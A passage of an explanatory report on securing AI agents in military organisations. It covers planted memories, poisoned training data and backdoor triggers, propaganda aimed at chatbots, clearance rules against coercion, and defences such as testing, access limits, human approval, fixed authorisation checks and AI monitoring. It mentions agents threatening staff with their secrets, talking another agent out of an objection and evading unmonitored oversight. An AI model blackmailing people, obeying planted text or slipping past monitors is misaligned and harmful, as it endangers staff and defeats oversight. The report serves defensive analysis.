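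A false note in an AI agent's memory file resembles a source placed in advance, who joins an organisation, behaves normally and becomes useful later. But a placed source has to get through vetting and keep up the deception for years, while the note arrives after any vetting of the agent has finished and requires no continued pretence. However, anyone who opens the memory file can read the note and delete it, if they recognise it as false among thousands of genuine ones.

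Ruan and colleagues tested planted memories along with three other kinds of attack. Existing defences let through between 13% and 66% of attacks, depending on the defence and the kind of attack. The researchers' own system, which revises its rules after each failure, let through 6.7% of planted memories. These tests began with the false note already in the AI agent's memory, so they measure only how often the agent acts on it. An adversary would first have to get the note saved, so the chance that the whole attack succeeds is lower.

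Attackers don't appear to use planted memory widely yet. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that most demonstrations have come from researchers. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that different research teams published four successful attacks on AI agents within ten days in July 2026, including one that used planted memory. Kasabji expects attackers to adopt the method as a hard-to-detect way to keep their access, since it needs no malicious program that a virus scanner could find.

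### Poisoned training data

An adversary could also try to influence the model before the organisation acquires it. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of public text, which could include text published by a foreign service.

Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain share of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment that contradicted this. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and mixed in documents that linked a trigger phrase to meaningless text. About 250 such documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish when the phrase appeared in a prompt, even though the largest model was trained on more than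 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

An intelligence service can't necessarily turn any model into a spy by writing 250 documents. The experiment taught models to produce gibberish, which is a simple response, and didn't show that the same number of documents could make a model leak files or leave facts out of a summary. Leading models also have far more than 13 billion parameters. The attacker would have to get the documents past the developer's filters, and later stages of training might weaken their effect.

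A 2024 experiment by Anthropic gives some reason not to rely on that last point. Researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training afterwards did not reliably remove the behaviour. However, the researchers had trained the models directly, which an outside adversary can't normally do. The 2025 experiment showed that a few public-style documents can plant a simple response, but neither experiment showed an outsider planting a more dangerous one that survives safety training.

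If someone did plant such a response in a model, the trigger could reach a closed military network the same way as the sentence about soup, inside a captured document. Like a person placed in advance, the model would need a signal, but unlike a person, it could not lose its nerve, change its mind or confess. It might also behave perfectly in every test that didn't include the trigger.

### The dispute over state propaganda

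Governments may also try to influence models by publishing propaganda in bulk. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages and seem to attract few human readers. Some researchers think the network publishes this material mainly so that it will be collected for AI systems, a practice they call "LLM grooming".

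NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 with false stories that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in about a third of their answers. Later that year, a study of four chatbots in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* found that only about 5% of answers repeated false claims. About 8% referred to a Pravda website, often to question it.

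The two groups asked different questions, which probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard based its test on stories the network was known to promote. The later study concluded that chatbots cited the network mainly when reliable sources had written little about the subject. On that view, the problem is a lack of good information, and the Russian sites fill the gap whether or not anyone designed them to.

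Neither study could establish that the propaganda had entered the models' training data. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a false story may come from a page the chatbot has just opened. The source of the error determines how long it lasts, because an operator can block a website the same day but can't easily remove a claim that a model learned in training.

Feeding an AI agent propaganda is also not much like recruiting it, since a chatbot that repeats a false story has been misinformed, as a newspaper reader might be. Propaganda could still mislead the analyst with the captured ledger. If she asks the AI agent about an obscure enemy unit, the enemy may have written most of the available material about it.

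## What would protect a military organisation in both directions?

A military organisation that uses AI agents has to protect its staff from threats by an agent, and protect the agent from outsiders who want to use it. It already has rules against the coercion of people, and most of those rules could have an equivalent for AI agents.

### How clearance rules treat coercion

In the United States, officials called adjudicators decide who may see classified information. They follow guidelines that the Security Executive Agent (2017), the authority responsible for clearance policy, issued for the executive branch. Adjudicators consider a person's whole life, and one of the nine factors they weigh is "the potential for pressure, coercion, exploitation, or duress".

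Under the guidelines, concealment is a concern if exposure could damage someone's personal or professional standing. It counts in the person's favour if they have taken steps to reduce the vulnerability, or if past sexual behaviour can no longer be used to coerce them. Promptly reporting a threat from a foreign contact, where an agency requires it, also counts in their favour.

These rules work best when people expect honesty to do them less harm than silence. The major in the hypothetical headquarters, who hid a gambling debt from her commander, can't be sure of that. The guidelines give credit for a good-faith effort to repay, but they also require adjudicators to resolve any doubt in favour of national security, so she could report the debt and still lose her clearance.

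### The exclusion of gay staff

For decades, US policy gave gay staff a strong reason to hide their sexuality. GAO's *Security Clearances* (1995), a report by Congress's audit office, traces the policy to a 1953 executive order that made "sexual perversion" a ground for removal from federal service. Agencies used the order to classify gay employees as security risks. In *Homosexuality and Personnel Security*, a Defense Department study, Sarbin (1991) writes that J. Edgar Hoover had called them security risks without citing evidence. The government reported more than 600 dismissals in 16 months, including some at the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture.

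The blackmail argument was partly circular. A foreign service could threaten a gay official because exposure would end his career, partly because the government thought he could be blackmailed. John Vassall's case showed that such blackmail did happen, and that much of the leverage came from the law.

Official studies found little support for treating gay staff as a special risk. GAO's *Defense Force Management* (1992) quotes a 1957 Navy board report that called the number of blackmail cases cited to the board "negligible". The board had no statistics to prove or disprove a greater risk, but it did think that gay sexual activity, like promiscuous heterosexual activity, could have serious security implications. Some intelligence officers told the board that a senior officer's affair with a subordinate's wife was a much greater risk than the ordinary gay man.

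Sarbin examined 117 Americans who had spied or tried to spy since 1945. He identified six as gay, of whom five had volunteered and one had joined a heterosexual friend. Sarbin concluded that none had been a target of blackmail, although one claimed to have been coerced. He also described a woman whom foreign officers threatened to expose as a lesbian. She refused to help them and reported the attempt, which meant revealing the secret herself.

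Six people are too few to establish a rate, and the study could not include anyone who gave in to blackmail and was never caught. Foreign services did look for such secrets. The Soviet handler of Clayton Lonetree, an American embassy guard, asked him which staff had something to hide, including any who were gay. But this is a better reason to help people disclose a secret safely than to dismiss them. Sarbin thought the vulnerability "virtually disappears" once a person is open about their orientation or ready to be.

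The armed forces still expelled about 1,500 people a year for homosexuality between 1980 and 1990. In 1991 the Defense Secretary called the security argument "a bit of an old chestnut" and defended the policy as necessary for combat effectiveness. The Defense Department objected to GAO's use of the two studies because neither had set out to examine discipline and morale, its main reasons for the policy.

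Civilian rules changed earlier. *Gays in the Foreign Service*, published by the American diplomats' association (AFSA), explains that federal employers lost the power to dismiss people for their sexual orientation in the 1970s, but restrictions on security clearances remained. Courts later required the government to show a connection between a person's orientation and their ability to do the job.

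In 1995, GAO found no case since 1991 in which any of eight agencies had denied or revoked a clearance over sexual orientation, though it relied on selected files and on people willing to come forward. In the earlier revocations it examined, concealment seemed to matter more than orientation itself. The Defense Department's written rules still required gay applicants to tell relatives and colleagues about their orientation or risk being refused a clearance. This removed the leverage, but by forcing applicants to disclose what a blackmailer would have threatened to reveal. The current guidelines forbid any adverse inference from orientation alone.

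An organisation could repeat the mistake with AI agents by dismissing everyone its agent could embarrass, which would make the agent's threats more effective.

### From vetting to testing before deployment

Adjudicators predict how an applicant will behave from her past conduct. A new AI agent has little history to examine, but testers can put it in the same situation a thousand times, which nobody can do with a person.

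A headquarters would need to test both directions. In some tests, the AI agent would find a secret about an officer who was about to replace it or cancel its task. In others, an outsider would try to use the agent through planted text, a false identity or a threat.

Even if an AI agent makes no threats in 300 test runs, it may still make them at work. An agent that made threats in 1% of such situations would have about a 5% chance of making none in 300 runs (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), but would make about ten in 1,000 similar situations at work. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble the work and that the model has not seen them in training.

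The headquarters would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the model, the tools or the standing instructions, and it could still miss a planted trigger.

### Reporting threats and suspicious text

An officer who receives a strange approach from a foreign contact should report it. An AI agent should likewise flag text written to give it orders, such as the enemy's paragraph about soup in the captured fuel ledger.

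An AI agent can't report an approach that it mistakes for a normal instruction. The headquarters therefore also needs a separate filter and a record of everything the agent reads, which the agent can't alter. These could reveal repeated attempts that the agent would not remember.

False alarms could still overwhelm the people who check the reports. Suppose that 100 documents in a million contain planted instructions, and that a filter catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless documents. It would raise 90 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. The numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever attacks are rare.

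Staff also need a way to report the AI agent. If they can reach the security office only through an email account that the agent manages, the agent can read the complaint. A telephone line or an office that staff can visit would avoid this. The major would be more likely to use either if she knew that reporting a threat would count in her favour when someone looked into her debt.

### Limiting what an AI agent can read

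Under the need-to-know principle, people may read a secret only if they have the right clearance and need the information for their work. Applied to an AI agent, the principle would limit the agent's access to personal information as well as military secrets.

Limiting what an AI agent can read helps in both directions. An agent that can't read about an executive's affair can't threaten to reveal it, whatever its training or aims. The same limit protects staff from an outsider who takes control of the agent, and reduces what the outsider can steal.

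This is harder for an AI agent that manages email, because private matters turn up in ordinary messages. The headquarters could at least keep such an agent away from medical, disciplinary and vetting files. If it wanted AI help with those files, it could use a separate agent that could not write to staff. It could also limit an agent to the messages needed for the current task, and regularly delete personal details from the agent's saved notes.

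These limits would make the AI agent less useful, since an agent that can't search old messages will miss some that matter. They would also not prevent a public attack like the one on the matplotlib maintainer.

### When a second person has to approve

Armed forces often require two people to approve a dangerous action, so that one disloyal or coerced person can't carry it out alone. In the usual version for an AI agent, the agent proposes an action and a human approves it.

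The approval protects the organisation only if the AI agent can't deceive the approver. An approver who reads only the agent's explanation is in a similar position to Demir, who briefly doubted his own warning because of an invented engineer. The approver should see the actual recipient, file or target, taken from a system that the agent can't edit.

Adding a second approver helps less if both rely on the same explanation. If each misses 10% of bad requests, both will miss only 1% when their mistakes are independent, but still 10% when one false summary misleads both in the same cases. A second AI agent may not be independent either, because the first may persuade it to drop an objection, as happened in Irregular's test.

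An approver also has to be free to refuse. The AI agent shouldn't have access to the approver's private messages or be able to contact the approver outside the approval system. Otherwise the organisation has given the agent both a reason to pressure a particular person and the means to do it. Even without pressure, an officer who approves hundreds of routine requests a day might stop reading them carefully.

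### Checking authority outside the model

An organisation can't safely rely on an AI agent to judge whether its own action is authorised, because planted text that has misled the agent about the action may also have misled it about what it is authorised to do. A separate program should make that decision, using rules that the agent can't change.

Mellafe Zuvic examined three widely used toolkits for building AI agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for payments. By default, all three let an organisation choose which tools an agent could use, but none checked whether a particular use of a tool, such as a payment to a specific account, was authorised.

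His program, ScopeGate, sits between the model and its tools and applies fixed checks to each proposed action:

1. The tool must be on the organisation's list.
2. Restricted details, such as the receiving account, must match approved values.
3. A payment must be a valid amount within the limit.
4. Where the rules require it, the action must carry a trusted key that helps prevent the same action from running repeatedly.
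5. If any check fails or causes an error, the program refuses the action.

The approved values have to come from people or records that the AI agent can't influence. If the agent could add an account to the approved list, an attacker could persuade it to do so before requesting the payment.

In a test with simulated payments, LangChain's default software sent money to an attacker's account, while ScopeGate blocked the identical request. ScopeGate also stopped all 48 prepared attempts to get past it. An attacking model then had 40 turns and was given the reason for each refusal, but all 29 of its unauthorised requests failed. In another test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate requests.

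The prepared attacks exposed a mistake in an earlier version, which accepted the special value "not a number" as a payment amount. Fixed rules are predictable, but the people who write them can still leave gaps. The results come from one independent researcher testing his own program, and he says they don't prove that nobody can bypass it.

ScopeGate refuses an unauthorised payment whatever caused the model to request it, so it can limit the damage from planted instructions and poisoned training. It does not stop a planted instruction from misleading the model, and it can't detect poisoned training. It also doesn't check the text the model writes for a user, so it would not detect that the model had left a fuel delivery out of a summary for an analyst.

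In the hypothetical headquarters, a similar check could stop the AI agent from forwarding the troop movement date to a supplier who isn't an approved recipient. It probably wouldn't stop the earlier threat to the major, because she is a legitimate recipient of internal email and checking the recipient wouldn't detect blackmail in the message.

### Official guidance and Google's framework

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on AI agents with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The technology site TechInformed reports the NSA described its focus as critical infrastructure and the defence sector. The NSA lists five areas of risk: excessive privileges, poor design or configuration, the agents' behaviour, the structure of connected systems, and unclear accountability.

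According to PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), the Five Eyes agencies advise organisations never to give AI agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk tasks. They also advise putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency, as quoted in Autokaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*. Reversibility matters for coercion too, because an organisation can't undo the disclosure of a secret the way it can restore a deleted file.

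Google published its own approach in June. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the company treats AI agents less like software tools and more like potential insider threats. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) compares an AI agent to a rogue employee who already has access to the office. Google still trains its models to behave well, but its AI Control Roadmap adds protections for cases where the training has failed.

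Under the US clearance guidelines, no amount of oversight can replace a person's integrity. An organisation has less reason to rely on the integrity of an AI agent, because a new version or a planted document can change its behaviour.

Google uses other AI systems to monitor an AI agent's reasoning, plans and actions. For low-risk actions that people can reverse, the company may review the records later. For the most dangerous actions, the monitor has to block the action before it happens. Monitoring has to be stronger for models that are better at avoiding detection, and the response has to be faster for models that could do more harm.

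Shah and Flynn give three measures of how well a monitoring system works: the share of activity it monitors, the share of bad behaviour it catches within that activity, and the time it takes to respond. A system that monitored 90% of activity and caught 80% of the bad behaviour there would catch 72% overall, assuming bad behaviour was equally common in the unmonitored activity. The real figure might be lower if an AI agent could tell which activity was unmonitored and misbehave there.

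Google has analysed a million coding tasks with a prototype monitor. Most of the events it flagged came from misunderstandings or agents too eager to finish a task, rather than hostile intent. This is useful experience with false alarms, but it doesn't show how often the monitor would catch an AI agent threatening someone. A model's bad reasoning might also mislead an AI monitor, as Anthropic acknowledged after the UK incident.

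### An AI agent with cyber tools or weapons data

If PAI Platform's summary is accurate, giving an AI agent either kind of access would go beyond what the six agencies recommend. A military organisation that did so anyway would need to apply the measures differently for each kind of access.

| Measure | AI agent with cyber tools | AI agent with weapons data | Evidence for the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
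| Testing before deployment | Tests whether it stays within its assigned targets | Tests whether it gives data to people who should not have it | Many model tests, often by developers on their own models |
| Limits on access | Approved network addresses only; no staff records | Only files that the person asking may open; no staff records | Mainly reasoning from how blackmail and theft work |
| Human approval | An officer checks each target against an independent record | An officer approves any transfer out of the system | Incidents in which people resisted or were misled, but no general success rate |
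| Checks outside the model | Blocks unapproved targets and tools | Blocks unapproved recipients and files | One researcher's tests with simulated payments |
| Monitoring | Stops dangerous actions before they happen | Looks for unusual searches and requests | Google's review of its own coding agents |

The UK incident shows why an AI agent with cyber tools needs firm limits. Copying the tools into a closed network beforehand, instead of leaving internet access open, would probably have kept the agent away from real developers. An officer who approves targets should also confirm who owns a system without relying on the agent's explanation, because the agent in that test was wrong about its target.

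If an AI agent with weapons data only answers engineers' questions, it needs no internet access and no permission to change the files. The software around it could give it the same access as the engineer who is asking, so that the engineer can't use it to get a file he isn't allowed to open.

Those limits protect secrecy better than accuracy. A false document could still lead the AI agent to give an engineer the wrong safety limit for a missile component, and a monitor would have no unauthorised action to block. The engineer would need to check the figure against an original record that the agent could not change.
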